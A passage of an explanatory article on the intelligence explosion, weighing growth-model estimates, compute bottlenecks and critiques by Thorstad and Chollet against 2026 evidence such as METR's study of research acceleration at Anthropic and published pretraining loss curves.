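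Another problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and Chan and colleagues give the transformer as an example. If laboratories stopped adding chips, new algorithms might bring smaller gains than the historical record suggests, and the true *r* for a software-only explosion would be lower. But the true *r* could also be higher, because most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out improvements in later training and in the tools that models use.

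Chan and colleagues also calculated how fast an explosion might be. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. On these figures, each halving would take 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

That calculation uses a surprisingly high λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. This modest change matters much less than the chance that *r* is below 1, which would prevent the speed-up altogether.

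### More researchers and better researchers

In the standard growth model, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe.

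The paper therefore divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with almost no computing power, but the research can't go faster than people complete the remaining tasks. Improving only capability spreads the same chips across more and more tasks, so the automated workforce never grows.

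Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, very close to the threshold, and 3.45 for capability. The capability figure is based on METR's time horizons and task lengths. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, so five doublings would leave people about 1% of the work they do now.

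The paper varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 runs. The ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates rather than known odds, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The runs are more useful for showing what to measure, because the speed of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

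The capability figure is less reliable than its distance from 1 suggests, because nearly all of METR's tasks specify the goal in advance. If choosing the goal is also a research task, a longer time horizon may not automate it, in which case the human share of the work will stop shrinking well before 1%.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a software-only explosion would have to rely on roughly the chips that already exist. How far this limits progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. The table compares four assumptions. All four give equal weight to labour and computing power, and hold computing power fixed.

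| How labour and computing power combine | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Either fully replaces the other | 5.5 times | about 500 times |
| Cobb–Douglas: progress = √(labour × computing power) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| Weak replacement (elasticity of ½) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Strict complements, like left and right shoes | no gain | no gain |

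The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case and 0 for strict complements. When σ is below 1, adding researchers alone cannot raise progress past a certain limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, it requires only *r* > 1, as before. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, *r* must exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, and nothing in the history of technology suggests that they can.

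To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money on between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in that time. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. These companies did, and the estimate for σ was 2.58, which allows for an explosion.

But training runs also grew enormously, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company could afford. Each of these had become more expensive relative to salaries. The estimate for σ was now −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. In this version, more efficient algorithms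 do not increase the number of experiments a company can afford, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same proportion.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI, that about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. If the ratio stayed constant, its level would not affect σ, but nobody knows whether it did.

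Later work has mostly clarified the question rather than answered it. According to Chan and colleagues, an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the leading models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

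A compute bottleneck would make the speed of progress depend on how fast companies can build and power data centres. Progress would still continue, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Loops that speed up only part of the work

AI may also help with some parts of its own development but not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". For example, a routine that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast through better programming. Progress surges while AI makes such gains and slows when they run out, unless AI has by then learned to improve something else.

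Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Training on checked attempts eases this limit in mathematics and programming, but biology depends more on physical experiments, which are slow and expensive.

Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only narrow capabilities. AI could get better at optimising AI at an accelerating rate, and become much better at mathematics and code, while improving slowly at messier work.

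They also tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiplied three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, which is unknown;
- the number of index points gained per unit increase in the logarithm of software efficiency, about 6.5.

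The product must exceed 1, so each index point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if AI had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive between those two models, which is probably an overestimate, the gain per point would be only 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

This is some evidence that the loop was too weak, but the conclusion depends heavily on the returns to research. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, which the generous figure of 9% would exceed. The average may also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

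### Thorstad's objection: the growth assumptions are too strong

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the leading defenders of an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary growth without supplying the strong evidence such a claim needs. He notes that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and every physical process eventually runs out of resources. He does not claim that any of these makes an explosion impossible.

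He criticizes, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the rate at which machine intelligence improves as effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of making further improvements. Suppose a system's intelligence doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort. Its rate of improvement is then proportional to its intelligence, *I*, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. Once the system itself supplies the effort, effort also grows with *I*, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic.

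According to a *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad replies that recalcitrance has been rising, because better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence. He is right that Bostrom's assumption is very strong. In the growth model, it amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find, and the estimates of *r* do not support that. But an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, and Thorstad's general point about ideas getting harder to find does not rule that out.

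The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in performance.

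Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, however. In chess, every additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so steady growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids this problem because the choice of scale cancels out. If a different scale makes capability respond less to better algorithms, it also makes research respond more to each unit of capability. The condition depends on how much additional research the better AI can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

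### Chollet's objection: intelligence is not in the machine

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist. In his account, a brain is one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence" (quoted in Crivello, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). On this view, a better brain would achieve little by itself.

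Part of Chollet's case was the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem concerns random problems and has no useful implications for the limits of AI. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online reply to Chollet, adds that people and animals already cope with a wide range of problems in the real world, which is far from random. These replies succeed, because an AI could do better than people in the real world without doing well in every conceivable one.

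Chollet also argued that exceptionally intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly exceptional things. Aaronson cited von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Chollet's observation that people do not recursively improve themselves is also a weak guide to AI, because engineers can copy software a million times or test a thousand altered versions of it overnight, and nobody can do either with a brain.

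His point about the environment is better, and it anticipates the models with bottlenecks. A brilliant researcher without a laboratory soon runs out of things to discover. For AI research, the laboratory is mostly a data centre, where AI can run experiments without waiting for cells to grow or factories to open. But a data centre's computing power is finite, so progress still depends on how much is available.

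Chollet's remaining argument is that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools and more scientists, yet advances only linearly (as reported in Mind Matters, 2018). If software efficiency had also grown only linearly while the number of researchers grew exponentially, *r* would have fallen towards zero, but even the estimate of 0.83 for chess is far above that. The meaning of linear progress in science is also unclear because, unlike software efficiency, it has no agreed unit of measurement.

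Doubts about general intelligence matter for what an explosion would produce. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates an explosion of speed from one of intelligence, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster does not necessarily have better thoughts. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar point about the growth model, in which *S* is efficiency. The equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and how far that labour could raise intelligence is a separate question. If Chollet is right that ability depends on the situation, the loop could still run, since it needs only skill at AI research, but it might produce a superb AI researcher that was no better than before at other work, such as running a hospital.

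### Limits, and the infinity in the equations

Software cannot become more efficient forever, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. As AI approached that limit, improvements would become harder to find and *r* would fall below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore treat the distance to the limit as one of three factors that govern an explosion, along with the initial speed-up and the returns to research.

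The distance to the limit matters most when *r* is only slightly above 1. In the example with *r* = 1.2, if software could improve about 1,000-fold (ten doublings) before reaching its limit, the pace would peak at only four times its starting level. With the values Chan and colleagues used, the same ten doublings would raise the pace about 15-fold.

Training time could also limit the acceleration. In the example, the eleventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run does now. For the acceleration to continue after that, each new model would have to bring more than one doubling, or training would have to get faster. More efficient algorithms can shorten training, and developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but neither reduces the time to zero.

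Ord defines the *generation time* as the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. If it has a lower limit, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, though the doubling time can still shrink towards zero if each generation brings a larger multiple than the last. To reach infinity, the generations must shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

If they did, the gains could be tiny, and could even shrink with each generation, as long as their sum grew without limit. Ordinary growth equations don't show how much generation time matters because they treat improvement as continuous, with no generations.

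Whether *S* becomes infinite also depends on the exact form of the equation. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *S* times its logarithm, rather than to a power of *S* greater than 1, *S* grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. The historical data are far too noisy to tell such equations apart.

A hyperbolic model must fail before its critical date, but Ord argues that it can still be useful if it describes part of the rise better than an exponential does, just as an exponential describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish that will eventually fill up. Physicists treat an infinity in their equations as a sign that something they left out must become dominant before that point. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the series ends at month 93, so the model must stop describing real software before then. The equation does not give the date when this happens or the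 level AI will have reached.

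## Measurements of whether AI is speeding up AI research

Showing whether a feedback loop has started takes data from inside the AI companies, because growth models cannot show this. Outsiders had very little of that data until late 2026. In November, METR published a study of progress at Anthropic, and OpenAI released a record of its models' pretraining loss since 2022. Anthropic released its own loss curve in December. Progress has probably sped up at both companies, but researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

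### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

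The main measurement was a combined benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic never released and dated them from the day most employees could use them. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters more, because an index of this kind has no natural unit and analysts have to assume how far apart easy and hard tasks lie on the scale. If the hard tasks lie further apart, recent models have improved more.

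| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the overall judgement of "about 2", shared by most of the team, rests partly on other evidence. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, on which AI has always looked best.

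METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. One researcher plausibly suggested that AI lets people try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

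Readers cannot check the 80% and have to take METR's word for it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is believable, since a list of what sped up its research would be useful to any competitor. There is some reason to trust METR, because it controlled its own conclusions and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

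Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The main index has a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

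### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their work is only one of the things that make models better. Cotra (2026) estimated the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

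Cotra separates effective compute into training compute and better algorithms. If training compute is growing no faster than before, the whole speed-up has to come from algorithms. Suppose each used to add one point of progress a year. To double the total from two points to four while training compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

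Experiments need computing power as well as labour, and she next assumes that the two have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function. Progress then rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays on its previous path, so finding better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months, keeping up the pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

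She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This helps much more than adding nine colleagues, who would often duplicate one another's work.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's estimates, assuming that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI and that half of all progress previously came from algorithms.

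| Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Speed-up in finding better algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

The 1.72 in the third row agrees with the 1.7 that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived from METR's figures. But the speeds that would not have surprised METR are consistent with anything from a doubling of labour to an 18-fold increase, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

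The Cobb–Douglas assumption matters just as much. If labour could fully replace experiments, the 2.4 in the third row would require an uplift of only about 4. If labour could only weakly replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of ½, no amount of labour could produce the 2.4, because progress would never exceed twice the old rate. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, computing power for experiments cannot limit progress as much as the more pessimistic growth models assume, unless AI has also found ways to learn more from each experiment. Alternatively, much of the speed-up may have another cause.

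### What employees say about their own speed

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The range in the table would also have fitted almost any answer from 2 to 18, which makes the agreement less striking.

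People can work much faster without producing much more of value. An analyst who draws ten charts a day instead of one, but only two worth having, is ten times as fast and perhaps twice as useful. METR (2026) surveyed people about speed and value separately. The median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

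Even these lower answers may be too high. In METR's first developer trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. To judge a speed-up, people have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and the more they rely on AI, the less recent experience they have of working without it.

An earlier Anthropic survey had put the productivity gain from the company's Mythos model at 4 times. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. It describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

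Anthropic has also used a staff survey to support the opposite conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, it cited the survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when few people answer. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished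 evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so outsiders could not have done the same check.

Counting what people produce avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies a more than twofold uplift for researchers if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

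If half of a researcher's time went to work other than coding, and all new code depended on that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that the other work has sped up too, or that people have found useful ways to replace it with code. But the extra code may be worth less. In a reply to Kwa, one reader described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often. AI may also write longer code than a person would for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

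### The loss curves

Pretraining loss does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own work or on a choice of benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Each was tested on how well it predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. He proposed that companies use loss to set common safety limits.

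OpenAI reports loss as *log-perplexity*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model scores 0.69 on a word if it gave that word a probability of 1/2, and 2.08 if it gave it 1/8.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right answer grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

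Such a bend is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, the curve flattens when effective compute grows steadily. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fixed share of the remaining loss above some minimum, so later increases remove less. For the curve to become seven times as steep, the logarithm of effective compute must have grown at least seven times as fast as before.

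This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and nearly all of the difference came from the training that follows pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. Loss does not measure those gains. The early part of the curve is flat because OpenAI was making its progress in that later training, and a flat start makes any later fall look dramatic.

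*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used for the Epoch index, 22 points correspond to about a 30-fold gain in software efficiency, none of which appears in the pretraining loss. A capability index combines the effects of both stages of training, so it cannot show which of them improved.

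The loss figures may also contain errors. Models split text into pieces, and GPT-4o splits it differently from GPT-4. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and loss per piece can rise even when the model predicts the text equally well. This could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a fall in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

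A change in training data is a more serious possibility. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code from one company, so if recent models were trained on much more code of that kind, their loss would fall further on this test than on newspaper text.

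Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Loss falls over time at both companies, but only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Neither curve shows whether people or AI found the improvements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Companies that had to stop at a certain loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

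### Other explanations for the speed-up

OpenAI's curve may have bent because the company could finally use research and computing power it had accumulated. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost exactly when the curve bends. gw adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that. Once it solved this, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and then use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for larger and larger training runs. Outsiders estimate that very large runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough for another one.

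The two lines fitted to OpenAI's figures imply that loss fell by roughly 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by roughly 0.12 in the nine months after that. Averaged over the four years, this is about 0.05 a year, a third of the rate in the last nine months. If improvements came steadily but were held up for two years and then released together, they could produce much of the bend without any help from AI. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems right for OpenAI's loss curve, but it does not explain the rise in Anthropic's index scores.

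In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now covers METR's study, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggests an explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up. On the Epoch index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Almost all of that doubling came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI assistants with the first doubling, because they were not yet good enough. The second may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. If so, each company sped up once, and the frontier is moving about twice as fast as before 2024, not four times as fast.

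Epoch AI provides independent support for the first half of this argument. In April 2026 it tested four measures of capability for acceleration and found that three had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Over the same few months, companies also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per question, so Epoch could not tell which change was responsible. Whatever the reason, progress can double in pace without AI doing much of the research.

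METR's best evidence for a lasting change is that newer internal models continued along the steeper line. This makes a single jump less likely, but it doesn't count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because nostalgebraist also expects the line to stay steep. The timing fits that explanation less well. Anthropic had offered a reasoning model since February 2025, about eight months before its pace changed, so it would have to have expanded reinforcement learning much later than it adopted the method. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still guessed that AI was the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess. At least one Anthropic researcher preferred another explanation, a "non-AI factor" whose name is also redacted.

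Larger models could explain part of the rise. If a company usually gains 15 index points a year and then introduces a bigger kind of model that adds 6 points at once, it gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual number, even though its research is no faster. Mythos is a step up in size of this kind from Anthropic's Opus models. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but says the unreleased models do not. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

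The data also fit a combination of a jump from model size and faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times when allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research. Most of the acceleration therefore remains even after a generous allowance for size. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently, though the errors in the scores are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

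Companies may also be improving their models faster on benchmarks than on anything else. The fourth measure in Epoch's test, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, the gains are largest where companies train for them, which is a good reason to doubt that AI is improving twice as fast at everything. It is a weaker objection to a feedback loop, because much of AI research is coding with tools, which companies do train for.

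Hiring is the most mundane possible explanation for the acceleration. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, and dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 50–100% a year. But steady growth in staff was already part of the old trend, so hiring could explain an acceleration only if staff were growing faster than before or the new people were unusually good.

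### Data that would separate the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things for 2027.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Progress continues to speed up as the models improve, including among models of the same size |
| OpenAI is clearing a backlog | Its loss falls more slowly once the backlog has gone |
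| Reinforcement learning reached each company at a different time | Each company speeds up once, however much its researchers use AI |
| Models have become larger | Scores jump when a new size appears, and models of the older sizes stay on the old trend |
| Companies are tuning for benchmarks | The acceleration shrinks on new tests that developers have not seen |

OpenAI is the most informative case for the third row because reinforcement learning has already accelerated its progress once. If its capability scores start rising faster a second time, nostalgebraist's explanation will no longer be enough. Companies that adopted large-scale reinforcement learning but make little use of AI in their own research would be equally informative, if any exist.

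The companies' existing records probably contain some of the answers. Each model's pretraining loss, training compute and spending on reinforcement learning would show which stage of Anthropic's training sped up and when. A company could also measure how fast its software is improving by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with its own recipes, training models of one size on each year's data and methods. If it had also recorded whether people or AI proposed and tested each change, it could estimate AI's share directly instead of guessing that it is 80%.

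A company could get even better evidence from an experiment that gives randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months and compares how much each team improves a training recipe with the same computing power. METR's trials with developers suggest that many researchers would hate this, and a company competing with others has little reason to slow down half its staff. But even a short trial would help separate AI's effect from the effects of hiring and larger models, which would be the same for both groups.

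### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is making research faster, public discoveries should be coming faster in fields where outsiders use it. In August 2026, METR collected records from three such fields and looked for a change around the start of the year. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, so METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

Reports of security flaws in software have risen sharply.

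| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to the date given | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

AI accounts for a large part of the increase in reported flaws for cURL and OpenSSL. Few of the reports for Firefox and Microsoft credit AI, so either the people who found the flaws did not mention it or they were looking harder. Many of the extra flaws are minor. Of the 15 that AI found in cURL, 12 had the lowest severity rating. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws grew by 45%, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10%, though exploitation can take months or years to discover.

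In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. Combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more important results. Established lists of open problems are a better guide to importance, but they are short. METR counted three problems from such lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

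The third field, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records. The chess engine Stockfish still gains about 50 Elo points a year, as it has since 2013. Its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has made five contributions to the record, but they account for a small share of the total gain. An AI system set a record in a similar contest for recognising images, cutting the time by about 23%, but an improvement of that size is not unusual for that contest.

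METR found this puzzling because researchers had shown in January that a simple AI system could beat the best known results on five optimisation problems for very little money. It suggested several possible reasons. People may have spent far more using AI to look for security flaws than speeding up algorithms. Some problems may suit AI better than others, and some of these records change too rarely to show a new trend within eight months.

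The lack of acceleration counts against the strongest claims about AI-driven research, because an AI that made researchers ten times as fast should make some difference to a public contest in training language models. But the people in those contests don't have Anthropic's internal models or computing power. AI companies also have good reason to keep training improvements secret, and the ones they announce can have a small overall effect. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

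AI companies may be limiting the public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic restricts how much its Fable 5 model will help outsiders develop leading language models, including with pretraining and AI chip design.

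## Long-run trends and economic statistics

Some of the evidence about a singularity comes from outside AI companies. For decades, forecasters have extrapolated trends in public records of computing, population and economic output. Economists have also looked in national statistics for the acceleration a singularity would bring.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

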